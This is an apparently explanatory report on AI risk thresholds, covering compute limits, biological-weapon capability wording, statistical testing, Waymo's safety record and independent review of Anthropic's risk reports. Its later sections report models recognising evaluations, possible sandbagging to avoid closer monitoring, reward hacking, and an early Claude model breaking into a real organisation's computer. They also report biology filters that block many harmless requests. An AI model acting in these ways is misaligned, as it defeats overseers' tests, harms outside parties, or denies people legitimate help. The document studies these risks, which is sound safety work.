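|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 15 months |
| Sixtyfold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 7 months |

At the sixfold rate, by about April 2027 a developer could stay below the EU's compute threshold and still match a model that was just above California's when SB 53 took effect.

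California's limit already misses important models from frontier developers. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a 10^26 limit on its own could miss capable models. He said it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules.

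SB 53 covers any developer that has trained at least one model above the law's compute threshold, and large developers must publish a safety framework. But developers must publish a report before release only for models above the threshold, so they could release a smaller, more capable model below the threshold without a report.

Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a limit of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. That makes the recommendation more credible, though the efficiency claim also flatters the company. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, lowering the limit by a factor of ten offsets only 15 months of progress.

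A fixed limit also covers more and more models that are far from the frontier. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 operations and two exceeded 10^26. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26. Not all would fall under EU or American rules, since developers might offer some only in other countries. Heim and Koessler saw reasons to lower a limit over time but also to raise it, especially if regulators learn that the models just above it are harmless.

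Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold, which would cover every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, which a small regulator could handle. But developers usually keep their compute figures secret, so the regulator would first have to find out how large the largest run was. A moving threshold could still miss a developer that is much more efficient than its rivals.

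The EU and California laws count the compute used in later training as well as in *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Heim and Koessler advised counting only pretraining, because later training usually took about 1% as much compute and at most about 14%. Including the later stages now looks like the better choice, because developers have come to rely much more on *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, yet it was more capable.

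### Alternatives to compute

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers agree on limits based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would stop at an agreed level until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely next words or word fragments. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the *loss*. Lower values of either mean better predictions.

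Loss has an advantage over compute because it falls when pretraining becomes more efficient, even if the training run is no larger. But it does not capture what the model learns after pretraining. Anthropic's chief scientist replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) reports the figures Kaplan used, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

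| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the far more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that such a limit would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximise its score instead of doing the task. In Anthropic's automated tests, its larger models have shown slightly less misaligned behaviour than its smaller ones. Kaplan noted that this result is hard to interpret because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

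According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, Pachocki had already acknowledged that loss misses gains from reasoning and that companies measure it on different texts. He proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, makes similar criticisms but still wants every developer to publish its figures, which would at least show how fast each company's pretraining is improving.

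Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including an index of what models can do after all their training. An index score depends on who calculates it. OpenAI's o3 scores 147 on Epoch AI's original index, with a 90% range from about 145 to 148.5, and 149 on Anthropic's version. Under a limit of 148, o3 would pass on Epoch AI's calculation and fail on Anthropic's. The practical difference is small, because Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year, which makes two points about seven weeks of progress. A larger drawback is that an index averages many skills, so a model with a mediocre score could still be very good at virology.

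Lawmakers can also base thresholds on the size of the company. SB 53 imposes its heaviest duties only on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Revenue is easy to audit, and better algorithms don't weaken the threshold. But a well-funded laboratory with no product to sell has no revenue, so it falls below the threshold however capable its models are.

The EU lets the Commission make exceptions to its compute threshold of 10^25 operations. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, after considering factors such as its benchmark results and number of users. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that the model does not pose such a risk. Designation works well for an unusually efficient model, but only if the Commission knows that the model exists and has the staff to assess it. A low compute threshold that required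 only a notification would help the Commission learn of such models, with little burden on developers.

### One capability threshold in three wordings

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for AI help with biological weapons. The table summarises the wording of their 2025 frameworks, which all three companies revise from time to time. Google DeepMind has only one level. Anthropic and OpenAI each have two, and the table shows the lower one.

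| | Who receives the help | What the help achieves | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | "Significantly" helps them make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Not stated |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Novices with a basic relevant background | "Meaningful" help that enables them to create a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
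| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm at a "severe" scale in reference scenarios | The same scenarios without the model |

The three companies' thresholds sound alike, but a model could cross one and not another. Suppose a model can teach a biology graduate to grow a dangerous bacterium but gives no useful advice on spreading it. It would probably cross OpenAI's threshold, which requires only that a novice can create the threat. Anthropic could argue that the model is below its threshold, which also mentions deployment. Google DeepMind would have to estimate how much harm the graduate could do with the bacterium.

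Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to a risk threshold, because "expected harm" combines likelihood with severity. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues had criticised developers for considering mostly whether a capability could cause great harm and neglecting how likely that harm was. The new wording addresses this criticism but makes the threshold harder for an outsider to check. A tester can observe whether students with a chatbot get further in a laboratory than students without one, but expected harm also depends on who might attack and how, and the company writes those scenarios itself.

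All three thresholds depend on imprecise words such as "significantly". A more precise threshold might be crossed when a model at least triples the share of science graduates who can complete a listed set of laboratory steps. The company would have to justify its choice of three, and testers would still need a reliable way to measure the change, but the company couldn't redefine "significantly" to suit a model it had just finished.

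The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, doesn't set a common level either. It is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, and all three developers have signed it. The Code names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. It mentions models that significantly lower the barriers for attackers or significantly increase the damage they can do.

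Each signatory then writes its own acceptance criteria. It must define measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities, with at least one tier above any the model has reached, and it may add risk estimates. It must explain why the risk at each tier is acceptable, leave a safety margin and go ahead only if the risks meet its criteria. This is close to what Koessler and colleagues proposed, except that estimating the risk is optional. Companies decide how much risk is acceptable, but the Commission can question their reasoning.

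### A risk limit in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 100 people try to carry out a biological attack each year, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI. The chance of a successful attack is then about 1 in 1,000 a year. If a successful attack would kill 1,000 people, the expected number of deaths is about one a year.

A developer decides that its new model may add no more than the same amount again. If every attacker can use the model freely, it may at most double each one's chance. But suppose safeguards stop 90% of misuse, so that only ten of the 100 attackers get any help. The model can then raise the chance of each of those ten elevenfold, from 1 in 100,000 to 11 in 100,000, before it uses up the allowance. In general, the highest permitted multiple is

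1 + allowance ÷ (attackers × unaided chance × share who get past the safeguards).

The next table changes one guess at a time and keeps the allowance at 1 in 1,000 unless it says otherwise.

| Assumptions | Highest permitted multiple |
|---|---|
| No safeguards | 2 |
| Safeguards stop 90% of misuse | 11 |
| Safeguards stop 99% | 101 |
| 90%, but there are 1,000 attackers | 2 |
| 90%, but the unaided chance is 1 in a million | 101 |
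| 90%, but the allowance is 1 in 10,000 | 2 |
| 90%, but the model tempts another 100 people to try | 1, so no help at all |

In the last row, the newcomers use up the whole allowance even if the model helps no one, because each has the same unaided chance of success as the original attackers.

A tenfold error in one guess can change the answer from 11 to 2 or to 101, and nobody knows the number of would-be attackers to within a factor of ten. A company could therefore defend almost any capability threshold by choosing guesses that support it, which is a strong reason not to let such a calculation decide anything by itself. The calculation is still useful for showing which guesses matter and for putting them in writing, where a government with better intelligence can correct them.

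A threshold based on how often attackers succeed with the model's help is safer than one based on how much the model multiplies their chance of success, because it is less sensitive to the estimate of their unaided chance. If that chance is 1 in a million rather than 1 in 100,000, the permitted multiple jumps from 11 to 101, but their chance with the model's help only changes from about 1 in 9,000 to 1 in 10,000. Koessler and colleagues make a related point about absolute and relative increases: a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

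A yearly limit on risk is convenient, but an estimate that covers only the next 12 months would leave out someone who starts using a model this year and needs several years to build a weapon.

### Marginal risk and its moving baseline

The allowance in the example is a limit on *marginal risk*, the risk that a model adds to what would exist without it. This is usually the fairer measure for a harm that people can already cause by other means. If instructions for causing the harm appear on the first page of search results, a model that refuses to repeat them makes hardly anyone safer. For a new kind of harm, such as an AI system escaping human control, the marginal risk is the whole risk because there is no earlier risk to subtract.

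But "without it" could mean a world with no AI, one with only the models already on the market, or one that also has the models competitors will probably release in the next few months. Suppose the yearly risk starts at 1 in 1,000, and each new model may add another 1 in 1,000 to the risk from everything already available. After ten releases that each use the full allowance, the yearly risk is 11 in 1,000, even though every developer has stayed within its limit.

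Competition makes this worse. Koessler and colleagues warn that if developers can include competitors' expected models in the baseline, each can behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. In 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks allowed each company to relax its safeguards, under certain conditions, if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without such safeguards. This reasoning is sound for a single company, since strict safeguards on one model achieve little if attackers can switch to another, but if every developer reasons this way, they all fall to the standard of the least careful one.

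OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 prevents this drift, because those tools will never improve. However, a developer could cross the threshold with a model that is no more dangerous than others people can already download. A fixed baseline also goes out of date if defences change, for example if more laboratories that make DNA to order start screening their customers. One solution is to keep a limit on the marginal risk of each release and add a separate limit on total risk, measured from a fixed year. Only a public body could apply the limit on total risk, because no developer knows what its competitors' unreleased models can do.

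### Comparing AI with nuclear power and aviation

Many proposals for AI thresholds cite nuclear power and aviation. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wrote *AI risk thresholds* for the international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. It asked governments to agree on common limits, as nuclear and aviation authorities have done. It proposed that experts first set interim limits in words, based for example on whether a model can copy itself or help make a pathogen, and later turn them into numbers where possible. The summit did not adopt any limits.

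The closest nuclear equivalent to a terrorist misusing an AI model is sabotage, and the American nuclear safety goals set no numerical limit for it. The nuclear example is therefore a poor argument for a numerical limit on AI-assisted attacks. It better supports limits on AI harms that are frequent enough to measure, such as bad medical advice, but developers' safety frameworks mostly leave those harms out.

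AI models also change much faster than aircraft. A frontier developer may replace its model within months, and the old model's record is weak evidence of how the new one will behave. Like the new American reactor rules, the EU's Code lets each company propose its own measure of risk, which makes companies hard to compare.

Aviation regulators have had decades of safe flying to confirm their safety thresholds. If the worst AI harms are irreversible, AI regulators can't wait for that kind of proof, which is a reason to set stricter limits from the start.

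*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Further objections to the comparison include that AI has uses throughout the economy, that software is harder to detect than nuclear material, that private companies lead AI development, and that people disagree about the risks. Some researchers respond by treating AI chips as the counterpart of enriched uranium, because chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. This is the best case for compute thresholds, but the comparison has limits. Better weapon designs have reduced the uranium needed for a bomb, but by far less than sixfold a year. Someone who steals a trained model can also copy it without the chips used to train it.

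Hatz thinks critics ask too much of the nuclear analogy. It can provide vocabulary, warn against past mistakes and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss, even where the technologies differ. One idea in the works Hatz reviewed is *affirmative safety*, under which the developer must show that a risk is below a preset limit, rather than the regulator having to prove that it is above. This rule concerns who must produce the evidence, so it can apply to AI even though the nuclear numbers cannot.

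CFG argues that an imperfect threshold protects the public better than waiting for certainty. This is persuasive for limits set in words. Experts can agree that a model shouldn't teach novices to make a pathogen even if they don't know how many would try. They would need to know that to defend a numerical limit, such as one attack in a million years, and few people who saw such a precise figure would realise how much of it was guesswork.

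## Whether a system can be shown to be below a threshold

A safety threshold is only as useful as the test for whether a system is below it. If a developer claims that its system fails less than once in a million uses, someone has to check the claim, preferably before the system is widely used. The simplest method is to run the system repeatedly and count the failures. This works well for common failures but badly for rare ones, which is a problem because the worst harms are usually rare.

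### The rule of three

Suppose each trial has the same chance *p* of failure and the trials don't affect one another. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. Unless *n* is very small, this chance falls below 5% when *p* exceeds about 3/*n*. Testers who see no failures in 300 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100.

The rule also gives the test length a limit requires, which is three divided by the limit. If one failure occurs during the test, the numerator rises from three to 4.7, and if two occur, it rises to 6.3.

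Aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure condition is one in a billion per flight hour. To show by testing alone that flight software meets this limit, it would have to run for 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take a single copy about 340,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 airliners flying for 30 years would supply only 3% of those hours.

In the early 1990s, two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, looked for ways around this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Running many copies at once helps, but not enough. If the chance of failure during a ten-hour flight is one in a billion, 10,000 copies would take 114 years on average to produce one failure.

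Butler and Finelli also considered fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating from the improvement. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. But each remaining bug causes failures less often than the last, so it takes longer to find. For the six programs they examined, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. A third idea is to have separate teams write the same program and choose the output by a vote among the versions. The reliability calculation assumes that the versions fail independently, and they concluded that no feasible experiment could confirm this at such low failure rates.

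Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, of City University in London, reached the same conclusion in 1993. They calculated that a program known only to have run for some period without failing has roughly an even chance of lasting as long again. Littlewood wrote in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are therefore "relatively modest".

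Flight software can still be reliable, but regulators need other grounds for trusting it, such as the disciplined development process that the FAA requires. But a system that receives one input a day, and that testers can run in a tenth of a second, would need only about 16 months of testing by Butler and Finelli's method. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Where they can, a company that merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

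### What Waymo's record can show

Road deaths are common enough for testing to be realistic. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the rule of three to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. However, they thought this was impractical before release, because 100 test cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years.

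Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, had covered nearly that distance by the end of June 2026, with 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver. The company compared its cars' crashes with those it would expect from human drivers in the same areas. The counts in the table are approximate and are calculated from the rates and percentages in Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*.

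| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With any injury | 1,020 | 180 | 82% |
| With serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

The first comparison uses about 180 crashes, enough that chance alone could move the 82% by only about three percentage points either way. Three serious crashes is a small number, but the reduction would probably still be 85% or more even if chance led to more serious crashes than expected from now on.

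Waymo made these calculations itself, but an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion. It examined about 50 million of Waymo's earlier miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports.

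Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse deaths separately. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after a passenger car hit them, according to the Arizona news article *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. Waymo's car may not have been at fault, but the death still counts in this comparison because the national death rate includes deaths regardless of fault. If it was the only death in Waymo's record, the 95% upper limit on Waymo's death rate is 4.7 divided by 271.3 million miles, or about 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles. That is above the human rate, so the record is not yet enough to show that Waymo's cars kill fewer people, although the injury figures make it likely. Waymo would need about 435 million miles in total with no second death, which is roughly ten months away at its recent pace.

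The record also covers only the conditions in which Waymo collected it. The comparison leaves out freeways, the cities get hardly any snow, and the company cannot adjust for some differences, such as the time of day. California has since barred Waymo's cars from freeways, in November 2026, after several entered a construction closure, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026).

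Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics object to Waymo comparing new cars full of expensive sensors with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers. They think the result mostly shows the effect of automatic emergency braking. This is a fair objection to a claim about Waymo's software, but not to a threshold based on whether the cars are safer than the traffic they join. A more serious problem is that Waymo keeps updating the software. The 271 million miles cover many versions, and strictly speaking each new version starts with no miles of its own.

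### Ten thousand failed attacks

A developer can test a chatbot much faster than a car, but even thousands of tests can't rule out rare failures. Suppose testers try 10,000 times to make a model explain how to produce a nerve agent, and fail every time. By the rule of three, the model could still comply with up to 3 in 10,000 such attempts. If one in 1,000 real requests is such an attempt, the model could give the instructions up to 300 times in every billion requests.

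The developer could run more attacks, since it can automate them and test many copies of the model at once. Three million attempts without a failure would lower the limit to one in a million. But the rule of three assumes that the trials resemble what will happen after release, and attackers look for methods that the testers missed. When one of them finds a prompt that works, others can copy it, so a single prompt can lead to thousands of failures.

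Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* summarises advice on designing safety tests that Anthropic published in November 2026. People often extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. A test of single prompts would miss this however many prompts it contained. Results can also change with details such as whether the questions are multiple-choice. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test of refusals, though it would be useless to a biologist and could be harmful to someone in a suicidal crisis.

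### Test budgets

A capability test limits how much computing a model can use, and the result can depend heavily on that limit. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave models different allowances of *tokens*, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, about 8% of its narrow hacking tasks were solvable only with at least 10 million tokens. One simulated network takes a human expert about 20 hours to break into, and no model did so with fewer than 30 million tokens.

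AISI also estimated each model's *time horizon*, here the length of hacking task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The best models had a time horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. If a safety framework set its threshold at a full working day, the same model would be below it with the smaller token allowance and above it with the larger one.

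Newer models gained more from a larger token allowance than older ones did, so a fixed allowance also makes progress look slower than it is. Over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Tokens keep getting cheaper, so a developer may correctly conclude that a dangerous task is too expensive for most attackers, but the same model could do it for less a year later.

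Giving a model more tokens doesn't always raise its score. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token allowance. Extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written. Testers can raise the allowance until the score stops rising, and AISI is trying to make this standard practice. The method can be expensive, because tasks that would take a person a week can require billions of tokens.

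### Outgrown tests

Failing a test is evidence that a model lacks a capability if the test is fair and adequately resourced. Once models pass nearly every task, the test can no longer show that they are below a threshold, or how far above it they are.

In February 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could complete half of software tasks that take a person about 14.5 hours. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 6 hours to 98, because METR had few tasks left that the model could not do. An interval that wide is not much use for deciding whether a model has passed a limit of, say, 40 hours.

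Newer models have made the problem worse. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the blog ai.rud.is, says that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability have *saturated*: scores have reached the top of the scale. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

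Testers can write harder tasks, but they also need to know how long each one takes a person. Timing a month-long task takes a month, and by then the developer may have a new model. Developers without a usable test tend to rely on less rigorous evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, but METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

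### Models that suspect a test

A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently than in ordinary use. AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 for *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an evaluation of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend).

This weakens the evidence from good behaviour, though it doesn't prove that the model behaved well because of its suspicion. The rule of three gives a rough measure of how much weaker the evidence is. Suppose a model does nothing wrong in 10,000 runs but suspects a test in 96% of them. In the worst case, those runs are no guide to how it behaves when it suspects nothing, so only the other 400 count. The upper limit on its rate of bad behaviour then rises 25-fold, from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 400. The limit could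 be higher still if the model had suspicions that it didn't mention in its written reasoning.

The same awareness can spoil tests of capability. Anthropic's August report considers the possibility of *sandbagging*, in which a model performs worse than it can. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, a model might do this because it is reluctant to behave dishonestly, or because it has a misaligned aim such as getting released or avoiding closer monitoring. Anthropic also warned that models may notice tests more often than its researchers believe. More realistic tests help, but researchers can't be sure that these tests have worked, because their methods for measuring awareness are also imperfect.

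Models also make the opposite mistake of treating a real setting as artificial. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real organisation's computer during a hacking exercise that a configuration error had connected to the internet. When Anthropic questioned the model afterwards, it never said that the organisation was probably an unrelated third party, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. If models learn to expect artificial settings, they may make this mistake and harm real people or organisations.

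### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

All these problems affected a judgement in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. Anthropic had previously rated it "very low".

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and did not test the models or inspect Anthropic's systems for the review, which they described as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

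METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. A model that cannot carry out a long, covert plan is unlikely to cause a catastrophe even if it is badly misaligned. This is a good reason for a low rating in July 2026, but it will stop holding as models improve, and it depends on capability tests that are becoming less informative.

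The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The doubt about detection is the most important criticism, because a reassuring result is weak evidence of safety if a dangerous situation would have produced the same result. As a hypothetical example, suppose that before reading the report, someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high. If Anthropic's methods would report "low" 90% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high, a "low" rating should reduce that estimate to about 14%. If the methods would instead report "low" only 5% of the time when the risk is high, the same rating should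 reduce it to about 1.4%.

METR can therefore reject much of the argument and still agree with its conclusion without contradicting itself. But a regime cannot rely on this sort of agreement for long, because two experts can share a best guess without being able to show a sceptic or a court that the model is below a threshold.

### Safety margins

When measurements are poor, a developer can act before the measured value reaches the limit. The margin should be at least as large as the likely measurement error. In AISI's tests, the larger token allowance raised the best models' time horizon sevenfold, so a developer that tests only with the small allowance would need to act when the measured horizon is a seventh of the limit. AISI had earlier estimated, using the small allowance, that time horizons for hacking doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, a sevenfold margin equals about 13 months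 of progress.

Stopping 13 months early would be very expensive for a company whose competitors didn't do the same. It would also deny people the benefits of models that might have been safe. Better tests can reduce the margin, which gives developers a useful incentive to pay for them.

A margin can also trigger a less drastic response than a halt. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it expected later models to come close to its next threshold for automating AI research. It therefore promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for each future frontier model, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. Such reports give the public more information but do not restrict what the models can do.

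No margin is certain to cover sandbagging, because a model that hides an ability could hide any amount of it. The error from a small test budget is different, since testers can estimate it by trying a bigger budget.

### Treating a threshold as crossed

A developer can also apply the safeguards for a threshold when it cannot rule out that the model has crossed it. Anthropic did this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model could give dangerous help with biological weapons, but it applied the stricter protections because it could no longer rule this out.

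As with affirmative safety, the burden of proof falls on the developer, which has the most information and the most to gain from release. This also means a failed or outgrown test leads to more caution instead of less. Legitimate users bear much of the downside of this caution. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, admits in a reply reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company's biology filters block many harmless requests. Biologists joke about the filters, and competitors advertise more permissive models.

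False alarms are hard to avoid when attacks are rare. Suppose a model receives a million biology questions, ten of them malicious, and its filter catches all ten but also wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It will block about 10,000 legitimate questions, or 1,000 for every malicious one. That may be acceptable to prevent a pandemic, but it would be hard to justify for a harm that is easy to repair.

"Ruled out" also needs a definition, or people will dispute its meaning instead. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research, even though it agreed that the risk was low. If the definition is too strict for any frontier model to meet, developers will treat every threshold as crossed, and the thresholds will no longer distinguish between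 models.

### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. They are useful when no single test can show that a system is safe, because the operator can combine test results with evidence about how the system works and what would contain a failure.

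Anthropic's August report has this form. Its section on misalignment makes eight main claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to Anthropic is very unlikely. Another claim is that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe even if this is wrong. The report also lists ways the argument could fail, such as models detecting tests more often than Anthropic thinks.

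Laying out the argument like this lets a critic attack one claim at a time. But words such as "very unlikely" can mean very different probabilities. Suppose "very unlikely" means a 2% chance that such misalignment exists, and "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance that the safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if it does. Then there is a 0.8% chance that the misalignment exists and the safeguards would fail. If "very unlikely" means 0.02%, that chance is a hundred times smaller, so a reader could accept both claims and still not know whether the risk is acceptable.

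In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, considers claims that a system is below a threshold too imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly. Nobody has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so Cotra would put less effort into checking companies' safety cases and more into producing new evidence for outside scientists to interpret themselves. That seems the right priority while the science is so young. But somebody has to decide whether to release the next model before the science matures, and a written argument with visible gaps is a better basis for that decision than an unwritten one.

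Safety cases take a lot of work to write, and even more to review properly. Anthropic's report runs to 186 pages. People who write safety cases also usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Contractors had finished its safety case a little over a year earlier. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years.

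Flexibility is another drawback. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticises Anthropic's current safety framework for requiring little more than a "strong argument", under rules the company can change at any time. The public then has to trust the company's judgement of its own argument. A fixed threshold avoids this, but only if someone can measure whether a model has crossed it.

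### Limits on incidents

A regime can also set limits based on actual incidents. It might require a developer to withdraw an agent after a set number of break-ins to outside systems, or to pause new releases until it has explained each break-in. Such limits don't depend on predictions or on whether the model detects that it is being tested, and they apply to the system people use.

Incident limits work only if people notice and report the incidents. Since 2021, American regulators have required Waymo to report every crash, defined as any physical contact with another vehicle, person or object. Infobae counts 797 such reports in six months. The president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety still considers current data collection inadequate for monitoring a large expansion of driverless cars.

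AI incidents are easier to miss than damage to a car. Anthropic did not disclose the January 2026 break-in by Claude Opus 4.6 until September, and it took eleven months to notice a gap in the filters that guard against chemical and biological misuse. If a developer detects only a quarter of its failures, then detecting none over *n* uses puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 12/*n* instead of 3/*n*. A strict limit can make detection worse, because a company that finds fewer incidents can keep its product on the market. Regulators can reduce this incentive by punishing concealment much more heavily than the incident.

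The other drawback is that somebody gets hurt before the limit takes effect. That may be tolerable for minor car crashes, but not for a pandemic. For the worst harms, a limit has to be based on earlier warning signs, such as an agent using a password without permission. These events happen often enough to count, but nobody yet knows how many to expect for each catastrophe.

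## What makes an overseer independent

Most of the evidence on whether an AI model is below a threshold comes from the company that built it. The credibility of that evidence depends partly on who checked it and what they stood to lose by finding a problem. Overseers nearly always call themselves independent, so outsiders can judge their independence better from their specific arrangements, many of which are recorded in a statute, budget or contract.

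| Part of independence | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Appointment and dismissal | Who chooses the overseer, for how long, and on what grounds anyone can remove it |
| Money | Whether the overseen party can cut, delay or withdraw payment |
| Information | Whether the overseer can demand records and question staff |
| Expertise | Whether its staff could repeat the company's analysis |
| Publication | Who approves the final text, and what they may remove |
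| Power to stop | What the overseer can forbid, and how quickly |
| Accountability | Who can overrule it, and whether they want the activity to grow |

An overseer can be independent in some ways but not others. For example, one with a secure budget but no right to see the company's records can criticise only what the company chooses to show it.

### Appointment and dismissal

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* made the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both helping a commercial nuclear industry get started and making sure its plants were safe. A strict safety ruling could therefore count against the commissioners' own success as promoters. In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC, giving safety regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and research and promotion to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. The five NRC commissioners got five-year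 terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

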